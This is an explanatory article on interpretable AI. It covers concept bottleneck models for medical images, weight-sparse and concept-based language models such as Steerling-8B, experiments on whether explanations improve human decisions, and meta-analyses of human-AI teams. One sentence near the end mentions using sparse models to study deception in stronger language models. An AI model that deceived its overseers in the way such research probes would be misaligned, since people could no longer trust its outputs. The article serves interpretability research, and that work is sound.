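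A vision-language model may also give the right label for the wrong reason. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) tested models on images after editing software had removed the lesion and doctors had checked that it was gone. If a model still gives the answer that fitted the original image, that answer cannot come from the lesion. A bottleneck trained on the model's labels could learn the same mistake and present it under the name of a medical concept.

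A compromise is to have experts label only some of the images. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) trained networks for cancer imaging with 10% of the concept annotations, then simulated a doctor who corrected every wrong concept. The benefit of correction depended heavily on the task, with the AUC for the diagnosis rising by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules.

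### Which finding should the doctor check first?

A radiologist has no time to check ten findings on every X-ray. A sensible order for checking them depends on how wrong each finding is likely to be and how much an error would change the grade. In the invented knee above, a one-step error in joint-space narrowing changes the grade by 0.6, and a one-step error in the bone spur changes it by 0.4. If the network is typically off by 0.2 steps for narrowing and by a full step for spurs, the expected changes in the grade are 0.12 and 0.4, so the doctor should check the spur first.

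The order of corrections can matter more than their number. *TRACE* (2026), a bottleneck model for judging how brain tumours respond to treatment, improved quickly over about the first five corrections and then levelled off when researchers corrected the most influential concepts first. When they corrected concepts in random order, making more than two corrections left the model less accurate than making none. Many of its concepts depend on one another, so if a doctor corrects a tumour's size but leaves the old percentage change since the last scan, the two values contradict each other.

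*ReCAP* (2026) addresses the related problem of choosing which concept to obtain next when the software that predicts concepts makes errors or gives no answer. Accounting for those errors made explanations shorter and markedly more reliable without reducing accuracy. The paper also found that a correct diagnosis can come with an unreliable explanation, so a hospital that checks only the diagnoses could miss faulty concepts.

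Published gains from corrections often depend on already knowing where the errors are. *NeRD* (2026), a system for diagnosing skin lesions, improved from 80.76% to 85.82% accuracy with an average of 2.26 corrections per case. But the researchers corrected only the 73 cases in which both the diagnosis and at least one concept were wrong. The percentages fit a test set of 395 images, which would mean 20 more correct diagnoses. If so, nearly three quarters of the 73 diagnoses stayed wrong even after every concept was right.

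### Corrections by people

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a concept bottleneck model to 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each doctor used it to diagnose ten pictures as melanoma or a harmless growth, and the model was right about 70% of them. Seven of the doctors changed concepts, 93 times in all, and 14 of those changes altered the model's diagnosis.

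The doctors' changes mostly made the concepts more accurate, but not the model's diagnoses. The researchers think the model weighted the concepts differently than a doctor would. Doctors who made changes were right 78.6% of the time and those who made none 78.0%, a difference far too small to be meaningful with 12 people. When doctors changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 82% for the other X-rays. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections help doctors adjust their trust in the model, but doctors may have changed concepts mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis.

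A larger study with members of the public had more encouraging results. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 705 people either to spot fraudulent emails or to tell two species of sparrow apart. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right 80% of the time. The table shows how often people were right:

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
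|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the model's concepts were slightly more accurate than the model, which scored 80%, and clearly more accurate than people without help. Complementary performance requires both leads, but the researchers tested only the differences between groups, not the small lead over the model. Overall, the groups that saw concepts were not significantly more accurate than the group that saw only the model's answer. Concepts did help people reject wrong answers about emails. In those cases, people who saw concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

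About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people shown only the answer, although those who used the feature may simply have been more diligent. The same exclusion made no difference on emails. Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when the task feels difficult and the concepts are easy to see. It is easier to check whether a sparrow has a striped chest than whether an email creates "time pressure". Medical findings can be hard to judge even for specialists, so the sparrow result may be too optimistic for radiology.

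*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known recent gain among doctors, using a model that is not a strict bottleneck. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 pictures of skin lesions with the model's prediction, and later diagnosed the same pictures with the prediction and an explanation in dermatological terms. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, with 34 improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. Having seen the pictures before may have helped, although the researchers cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly. The model had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on the test set that supplied the pictures, so the doctors might have done better by always following it.

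That model predicts the diagnosis and the concepts as separate outputs. Its description of a lesion may be correct but have played no part in the diagnosis, and a dermatologist who changed the description would not change the diagnosis. The study is therefore evidence that medical terms help doctors, but not that the model has to base its diagnosis on those terms.

Few other studies have tested concept bottlenecks with clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations and found concept bottlenecks in only two. In one of these, 46 clinicians in six hospitals mostly found the explanations of pregnancy scans useful. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and only two of those found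 that they did.

### What a fixed list leaves out

A bottleneck of named findings does little harm in knee grading, even though it blocks anything the network may detect in an X-ray that doctors have no name for. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the ten recorded findings together predicted the grade with an error of only 0.16, compared with 0.42 for the best networks. The zeros entered for healthy patients may make the 0.16 artificially low, but radiologists also use these findings to assign the grade. Most of the networks' error therefore seems to come from misreading findings on the list.

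The objection is stronger when the correct answer comes from a source such as a biopsy or the patient's later health, rather than from a doctor's reading of the image. Doctors' concepts may then miss part of what the image can reveal. Rare findings are a problem even for knee X-rays. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the recorded findings, including cysts, because too few X-rays showed them for a network to learn them well, so a radiologist who sees a cyst has no entry for it to correct.

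One way to handle an incomplete list of findings is to add a second route from the image straight to the diagnosis. The network can then use whatever the list omits, but correcting a finding no longer has a clear effect, because the second route may still carry the network's original estimate of it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) goes further and defends leakage, partly because relying on the bottleneck alone can make predictions substantially less accurate. Accepting leakage may be reasonable for software that sorts images without a doctor. But a doctor who checks the prediction by checking the findings needs to know how much of the prediction the findings leave unexplained.

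The list of concepts may also block information that the network should not use, such as the background of a photo. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto one kind of background for training and changed the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network then misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Species with different backgrounds shared concepts such as wing colour, so the background was less useful for predicting those concepts. The researchers warn that a different list of concepts might not give the same protection.

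Mahinpei and colleagues propose using leakage to improve the list of concepts. If a network predicts the diagnosis much better from the raw scores than from rounded ones, the raw scores probably contain useful information that is missing from the list. Experts can look for it and add it as a new concept or divide an existing concept into finer ones. The researchers did this only with an artificial example. In a hospital, doctors would have to recognise the pattern to name it, and if they couldn't, they would have to choose between a more accurate prediction and one they can check.

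## Language models designed to be readable inside

The networks for patients, students and X-rays each did a single task. Many people now take advice from language models, which can answer questions on almost anything and write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A list of ten findings chosen in advance could not cover everything people ask them. Researchers have nevertheless built language models whose structure is meant to show what an output depends on, either by removing most of the network's connections or by passing its predictions through named concepts. These models are far smaller than the strongest ones in use.

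### A network with most of its weights at zero

In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, one neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to discourage this overlap by allowing each neuron only a few connections. After every training step, their method keeps the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

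The researchers trained the models on Python code, then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest "circuit" that could still do it. They removed units by freezing them at their average values, as long as the circuit still met a fixed standard, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They measured interpretability by the number of connections left in the circuit.

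Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit that chooses closing quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a part of the network that fetches information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. That value determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

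The circuits are fairly faithful by Gao and colleagues' tests. A circuit still does its task when the rest of the model is frozen, and the model does the task badly when only the circuit is frozen. The researchers accept that freezing units is an imperfect test.

More convincing evidence came from a circuit that determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a high average indicates a nested list, which needs two. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so the researchers expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

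An explanation based on one task may not hold for another, because the same weight can have different functions in different circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore tested weights one at a time and found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

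Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. People still have to work out what each circuit does. This took about a day for each of the three circuits the researchers studied closely, which they had chosen because the circuits looked simple.

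The researchers also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's values, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other type. A second such experiment had a weaker effect.

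### Passing predictions through named concepts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, adapted the concept bottleneck from image models to language. Their model for sorting texts into categories takes five steps to build:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each category, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. The four datasets had between 208 and 476 concepts each.
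2. Another model scores how close each text is in meaning to each concept.
3. A correction sets a concept's score to zero if the text belongs to a different category from the concept.
4. The language model learns to reproduce the scores in a layer with one neuron per concept.
5. A weighted sum of these neurons, with few large weights, predicts the category.

Accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary model's on all four datasets, and slightly higher on two. The ordinary model was of the same type. Without the third step, which uses the correct answer to change the concept scores, accuracy was one to five points lower than the ordinary model's. If a customer loved a restaurant but called it overpriced, the training score for "overpriced" is zero. The neuron may therefore learn something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", a form of concept leakage. A reader who sees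 that the neuron is inactive could wrongly conclude that the customer didn't complain about the price.

Sun and colleagues tested what they call faithfulness by asking crowd workers for ratings. The workers rated how well each concept's name matched the texts that most activated that concept, giving an average of 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. They also tended to prefer the new model's explanations. The ratings suggest that the names are reasonable, but the preference measures the explanations' plausibility, since the workers could not see what the model had computed.

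Removing a concept is a better test. When the researchers removed "overpriced", the predicted sentiment of 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive, and another language model found a complaint about high prices in 79% of those reviews. In the other 564, either the neuron responded to something else or the checking model missed the complaint.

Generating text is harder than classifying it, because no short list of concepts can determine every next word. The text-generating version, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, therefore has unnamed neurons as well as named ones. The model could then store the same information in the unnamed neurons and not use the named ones. To discourage this, a small classifier learns during training to predict the concept from the unnamed neurons, and a penalty adjusts those neurons to make the prediction fail. With the penalty, raising the value of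 the neuron for a news topic produced text on that topic 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the penalty.

The concept model's text was generally somewhat less fluent than that of an ordinary model trained on the same data. Sun and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when another language model predicts a text less well. The concept model's restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 13.0, against 6.6 for the ordinary model, and its news had 18.3 against 12.5. It did slightly better than the ordinary model on one of the four datasets. Sun and colleagues consider such differences small because perplexity can reach about 500 for text that is not fluent.

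The bigger limitation for a reader is that the named neurons cover very little. The news model had four, for world, sport, business and technology. A reader can use them to explain why an article is about sport, but not why it reports that a particular team won.

### Steerling: 33,000 named concepts

The company Guide Labs has tried to cover far more of what a language model writes about. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe the method. An ordinary language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, and its final layer uses that list to score every possible next token. Guide Labs put a concept module in between. The module gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1 and rebuilds the summary from the active concepts. Because the final layer only multiplies and adds, the score of token y is

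score(y) = Σ wᵢ (vᵢ · t),

where wᵢ is the activation of concept i, vᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the concept, and t is the list of weights that the final layer uses for token y. Each term in the sum is exactly what one concept contributed.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model has about 33,000 concepts that its makers labelled in the training text, about 100,000 that it learned on its own, and a "residual" for information the concepts don't capture.

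Suppose a doctor uses such a model to sort referral letters, and it has to choose between "urgent" and "routine". The table gives invented contributions to the difference between the two scores:

| Source | Push towards "urgent" |
|---|---|
| Chest pain (named concept) | +0.9 |
| Clinical tone (named concept) | +0.1 |
| A concept the model formed itself | +0.8 |
| Residual | −0.3 |
| Total | +1.5 |

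If the model has only two options, a total of 1.5 gives "urgent" a probability of 82%. The doctor knows that the chest pain came from a pulled muscle, so she deletes the chest pain concept. The total falls to 0.6 and the probability to 65%. The model still chooses "urgent", but now mostly because of a concept that may have no name she can understand.

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for more than 84% of the contribution to Steerling's tokens, and that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% combines the named concepts with those the model formed on its own, so it does not show how much of a prediction a user could read. People have to interpret the model's own concepts after training. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes some that are easy to name, such as British spelling and typing errors.

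According to a forum post about *Steerling-8B*, training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Under the formula, changing a concept's activation does change the scores, which partly answers this objection. But the activation may still not mean what its name suggests, as with the "overpriced" neuron.

To measure how the concept module affects performance, Ismail and colleagues trained models of three sizes with and without it, in two families of language model. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same either way, especially for the larger models. The researchers call interpretability a "fixed tax" because adding the module did not noticeably slow the improvement from more computing.

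The released model also did better on average than LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two models from 2023, although it was trained with less compute. Guide Labs describes its performance as "within range" of models trained with two to ten times as much.

### Opening an ordinary model afterwards

The alternative, mechanistic interpretability, is to study an ordinary model after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a combination of a few features, which people then try to name. By mid-2024, researchers could use it on models with billions of parameters, which are far too large for weight sparsity. However, the features can duplicate one another, split into narrower ones or change with the random seed, and Gao and colleagues warn that the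 resulting circuits may partly reflect the tool instead of the model. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims about a model's workings. They also warn that partial understanding can create false confidence, and say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to address the most serious failures.

With any approach, researchers can test whether an explanation is useful by checking if it helps people predict the model's mistakes or correct its behaviour. The bracket circuit led the researchers to an error they had not seen, and removing "overpriced" mostly corrected the model's behaviour.

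A fair test also needs a comparison with simpler methods. Sun and colleagues did not score the ordinary model on topic control, although a user could prompt it to write about sport.

### What a doctor or caseworker could check

The bracket circuit is useful to a developer, who can add long lists to the training data. A circuit would not help a caseworker who asks a model whether a family's file needs urgent attention. Even if somebody found the one behind the model's answer, she could not compare its neurons and weights with anything she knows about the family.

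Named concepts are closer to what she needs, but many describe a text's topic rather than the facts of the case. Guide Labs' examples include "legal", "medical" and "apology". A concept for chest pain could be active even when a letter says "no chest pain". The X-ray networks avoided this by learning from radiologists' records of whether each finding was present. A language model for casework would need labels such as "the family has received an eviction notice", with a separate label for files that say it has not.

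The caseworker would also need to see which sentence in the file activated the concept. Steerling can point to words in the input using integrated gradients, a feature attribution method that estimates how the result changes as the input gradually replaces a blank text. Tracing a concept back to the file therefore relies on the same kind of estimate as a post-hoc explanation, even though the step from concepts to the next token is exact.

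Long answers are also harder to explain, because the sum explains only one token. An answer may have hundreds, and each depends on the ones before it. If the model writes that the family is behind with its rent and then writes "urgent", the concepts that contributed to "urgent" may come from the model's own sentence. The caseworker would have to trace that sentence back to the file, and the software would have to show her when much of the answer comes from unnamed concepts or the residual.

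Even then, only an experiment could show whether she makes better decisions. Guide Labs has published measures of how well the model detects concepts, how much it uses them and how it performs on benchmarks, none of which involves a person making a decision.

### Will the strongest models be built this way?

Weight sparsity requires extra computation, which is enough on its own to explain why developers of the strongest models do not use it. Gao and colleagues expect that networks with zeros scattered among their weights will never approach the efficiency of ordinary ones.

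Even if the concept module reduces a model's quality only slightly, making up the loss can take much more computing. Ismail and colleagues describe a model's error as roughly 10^a · C^b, where C is the amount of computing and b is negative. If the module raises a but leaves b unchanged, the error is higher by the same percentage at every scale. If that increase is 2% and b is −0.05, a developer would need about 1.02²⁰, or 1.5, times as much computing to get back to the original error. This may be acceptable for a small model, but it is a strong reason for a company training one of the largest models to leave the module out. Guide Labs also trains its models from scratch on text with concept labels throughout, so a company could not simply add the module to a finished model.

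Ordinary models can also give users an apparent reason for an output by writing out their reasoning, which takes far fewer resources than building a model to be readable inside. A later case covers whether this helps doctors.

There are some reasons to expect progress. Gao and colleagues found that making sparse models larger, while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, could make them both more capable and more readable. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to use bridges to study narrow behaviours such as deception in stronger models. Software that interprets circuits automatically could save researchers much of their time. Guide Labs has begun to turn its model into a product. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes it as a research preview available by invitation.

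However, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Steerling's results do not settle the question either, because the model was compared with and without its concept module on short multiple-choice questions, and people use the strongest models for much longer work. Concept modules seem more likely to spread than sparse weights, probably first in specialised products whose buyers will accept a somewhat weaker model if they can trace and edit its output.

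## Pricing flats with a transparent model: what an explanation is worth to a decision

To find out whether a readable model improves decisions, researchers have to compare it with an unreadable one that makes the same predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* with a task anyone can attempt, estimating what flats on New York's Upper West Side had sold for.

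Their model was a weighted sum of two features. It priced a flat at $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000, so a 750-square-foot flat with one bathroom came to $840,000. A larger version kept these weights and added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers chose ordinary flats for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000.

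The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. The other four had the model with either two or eight features, shown either with its weights or as a black box. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, so the four groups with a model differed only in how the screen presented it. After ten practice flats with the real prices revealed, the people with a model went through twelve more. For each flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

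### Better guesses about the model, but not about the price

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed this kind of guessing as a test of interpretability, and by that test, that version was the most interpretable of the four.

It did not help these people use the model better. On ordinary flats, their estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people with the eight-feature black box, although moving closer would have reduced their errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* lists the average errors as $331,000 for people alone, $200,000 for the model alone and $232,000 for people with the model. Having the model therefore gave people about three quarters of the improvement they would have got by copying its predictions. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000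 difference in how closely the two groups followed the model, so it could have missed a smaller one.

The eight-feature model with all its weights on display gave the worst results. People were worse at guessing its predictions, followed it less closely and made larger errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the pattern appeared again in their second experiment. One weight may have put people off because a reader could easily take it for a mistake. The model lowered its price estimate for each additional room because it had already counted the bedrooms and bathrooms. Doctors could misread the pneumonia model's curves for urea and creatinine in the same way.

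### Flats with too many bathrooms

The last two flats tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. One was a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one-bedroom flat of 726 square feet with three bathrooms. The two-feature formula values the invented flat at $1,516,000, but would value it at $816,000 if it had one bathroom. Few buyers would pay $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat.

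People who could see the weights had the cause of the error in front of them, yet on the invented flat they stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box. On the real flat, they made larger errors than people with a black box, and people with no model at all did best. (The invented flat has no true price, so the researchers could measure only how far people moved away from the prediction.)

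Three more experiments looked for the reason.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of showing the weights on badly overpriced flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | People corrected the price less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the country | People corrected the price less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before they met the model | No significant difference |
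| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about the unusual layout | People corrected the price less, but only without the warning |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers on the screen drew attention away from the flat. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind, may also have contributed. People who understood the formula had just guessed its inflated price, whereas people with a black box had guessed something lower. But the harm remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so anchoring on that guess cannot fully explain it. The warning's success is consistent with distraction but does not prove it, because nobody recorded what people looked at.

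This result is compatible with the pneumonia case, in which researchers and doctors examined a model before anyone used it on patients. The flat-price researchers also benefited from a readable model, because they could tell from the large weight on bathrooms which flats it would overprice. Weights that help someone audit a model can distract someone who has to price one flat after another. The researchers suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, but they did not test this.

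### Explanations that make any answer more convincing

A list of weights describes the whole model, whereas each explanation in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* supported a single answer. People judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, the software highlighted the words that counted most towards the model's answer. For the logic questions, it showed a short argument the researchers had prepared. They chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions.

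On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the model's answer and its confidence, and 88% with highlighted words as well. The last two figures are almost equal because highlighting made people more accurate when the model was right but less accurate when it was wrong. With a model that is right 84% of the time, a gain of two points on its right answers offsets a loss of about ten points on its wrong ones. The arguments for the logic questions had the same two effects.

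Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about one, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by five points over showing only its confidence. Most people found those reviews easy, so they may have noticed the model's mistakes and become more careful.

To improve the explanations, one of the researchers picked out convincing phrases by hand. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these explanations found the assistance useful, against 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence, but they were not significantly more accurate. The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

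### How much could an explanation add?

If an explanation raises accuracy by one point, it may have failed or achieved nearly all the improvement that was possible. To tell which, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose calculating the possible improvement in advance. This requires listing the possible actions and the possible facts about the case, with a score for each combination and the probabilities.

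In the main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not ordering one scores a fixed amount in between, here 0.5. Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. If the doctor knows nothing else, ordering a biopsy for everyone scores 0.30 on average and ordering none scores 0.50. The baseline is the better of these two scores, 0.50.

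Now suppose that a perfect reading of the X-rays would put a quarter of patients at a 90% risk and the rest at 10%. The doctor should order biopsies only for the high-risk quarter, which scores

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60.

This is the rational benchmark, the highest average score that anyone could reach with that information. The general formula is

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V] ],

where V is the information about a case, a the action, s the true state of the patient and u the score. The inner part finds the best action for each case, and the outer part averages over all cases.

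Guo and colleagues call the difference between benchmark and baseline, here 0.10, the theoretic value of explanation. It depends on the decision and the information about each case, and is the same for every method of explanation. If it is close to zero, there is no need to run an experiment, because telling the cases apart would hardly improve the decisions.

People already use some of the information without help. Suppose that doctors who see the X-ray and the prediction, but no explanation, order biopsies for 20% of patients, and that three quarters of these patients have the disease. Their decisions score 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.55. The remaining 0.05 is the human-complementary value, the most that an explanation could still add. (Guo and colleagues calculate it from the best score that an ideal agent could reach knowing only the doctors' decisions. In this example, the agent would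 simply follow the doctors.)

The behavioural value is the explanation's actual effect on people, which takes a randomised experiment to measure. If doctors with the explanation score 0.57, the behavioural value is 0.02, or two fifths of what was left to gain. It can also be negative, as it would be for displaying the weights when a flat had three bathrooms.

### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

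Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from a case's features and the model's prediction is worth nothing to an ideal agent who already has both. In symbols, with X for the features, Ŷ for the prediction and Z for the explanation,

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The proof depends on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. An agent that has the features and the prediction could work out the explanation for itself, so seeing the explanation cannot change its estimate of the patient's risk or its best action.

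By the same reasoning, the prediction is worthless to an ideal agent who has all the features the model used. People in the flat-price experiments had all those features, but the model still cut their average error by about $100,000, so the ideal agent is evidently a poor description of people. The proposition shows that the benefit of an explanation has to come from something the ideal agent has and real people lack.

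The ideal agent knows the probability of every outcome for every combination of features and prediction. It therefore already knows how often the model is wrong, including that the formula overprices one-bedroom flats with three bathrooms. A real buyer doesn't know about this overpricing but could learn of it from the weight on bathrooms. That weight is the same for every flat, so it is information about the model rather than the flat.

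The ideal agent also extracts all the information in the features without effort. Guo and colleagues describe two more realistic agents, one that receives only a blurred version of the features and another that knows the odds but does not always choose the best action. An explanation can help the first agent by making the evidence easier to read, and the second by helping it judge whether the prediction is correct.

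Finally, the proposition assumes that the person has all the model's inputs. A teacher who sees only a red label doesn't have them, so the result does not apply to her. An explanation that mentions 25 absences may tell her something about the student that she didn't know.

An explanation is also of limited use to someone who has no idea how features or predictions relate to outcomes because, as Guo and colleagues point out, that person has no grounds for judging it. To help them, the explanation would have to directly give the probability that the prediction is right. A confidence score already does this, which may be one reason why explanations so rarely do better than confidence scores.

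### Estimates from hospital records and earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays, kept the same score of 0.5 for no biopsy, and estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. Better use of the X-rays could therefore improve this decision considerably.

The figure is more a demonstration than a medical finding. The researchers identified the disease, heart dysfunction, from blood tests and simulated the "doctors' decisions" by applying a rule to radiologists' reports. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the simulated decisions contained almost no useful information for this choice. There would probably be less to gain over real doctors' decisions.

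The estimate also depends on how Guo and colleagues grouped the images. No two X-rays are identical, so an agent that memorised the outcome for each one would appear perfect. They therefore grouped similar images and checked that the agent scored about as well on patients it had not learned from. This makes the benchmark more realistic, but a radiologist who sees differences within a group could score higher.

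They also applied the method to two earlier experiments with people. For the beer and book reviews, the behavioural value of the explanations was between −0.02 and 0.01. With one exception, the explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own judgements already contained. If the researchers had calculated this before the experiment, from a small group who saw no explanations, they would have had little reason to expect a gain.

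In the other experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they do badly without help. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). This result is close to the case of random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, so a high behavioural value does not show that an explanation is faithful.

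### What more than a hundred experiments found

Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of "370 studies" in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions, but 370 is the number of effect sizes. The meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered 106 experiments from 74 papers. One experiment can supply several effect sizes, for example by testing several kinds of advice.

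Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By this measure, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Neither result depended significantly on whether the AI gave an explanation.

Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when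 to trust the AI.

The finding about explanations comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and software. The comparison groups highlighted words, similar examples and lists of weights into one category. Explanations could therefore help in some conditions and do harm in others even if their average effect is near zero.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found signs of such a split. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations and this feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, with a 95% credible interval from −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (g = −0.31, from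 −0.48 to −0.11).

This fits the analysis of the ideal agent, because feedback lets people learn when a model is likely to be wrong. But the positive estimate rests on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied the feedback, either. In the beer and logic tasks, people received feedback after every answer, and explanations still made wrong advice more convincing.

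Feedback is also harder to provide outside an experiment. A teacher who is warned that a student may fail finds out months later whether the student passed. If she helped and the student passed, she cannot tell whether the warning was wrong or her help worked.

The newest evidence is a little more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, read and summarise 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone.

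The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and they did not adjust for multiple comparisons. If the link is real, one reason could be that a language model's explanation can include facts or arguments the person had not thought of, whereas highlighting only points to words already on the page. A later case covers how doctors fare with such explanations.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

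*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple theory of why explanations so often fail, which is that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the prediction. If software answers that a lease allows pets and points to the clause, the tenant can read the clause and check the answer. The weights in the flat-price model don't allow this check, because they show how the model reached $1.5 million but not what the flat sold for. The paper argues that for most decisions, no method of explanation lets a person verify the prediction.

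Even when people can check a model's advice, doing so takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit, and tests this in a series of experiments. When the task was hard to do alone, people used the explanations and followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the prediction. When the explanation was hard to understand, people were less likely to use it and followed wrong advice more often. A bonus for correct answers reduced this over-reliance. People also gave up some money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

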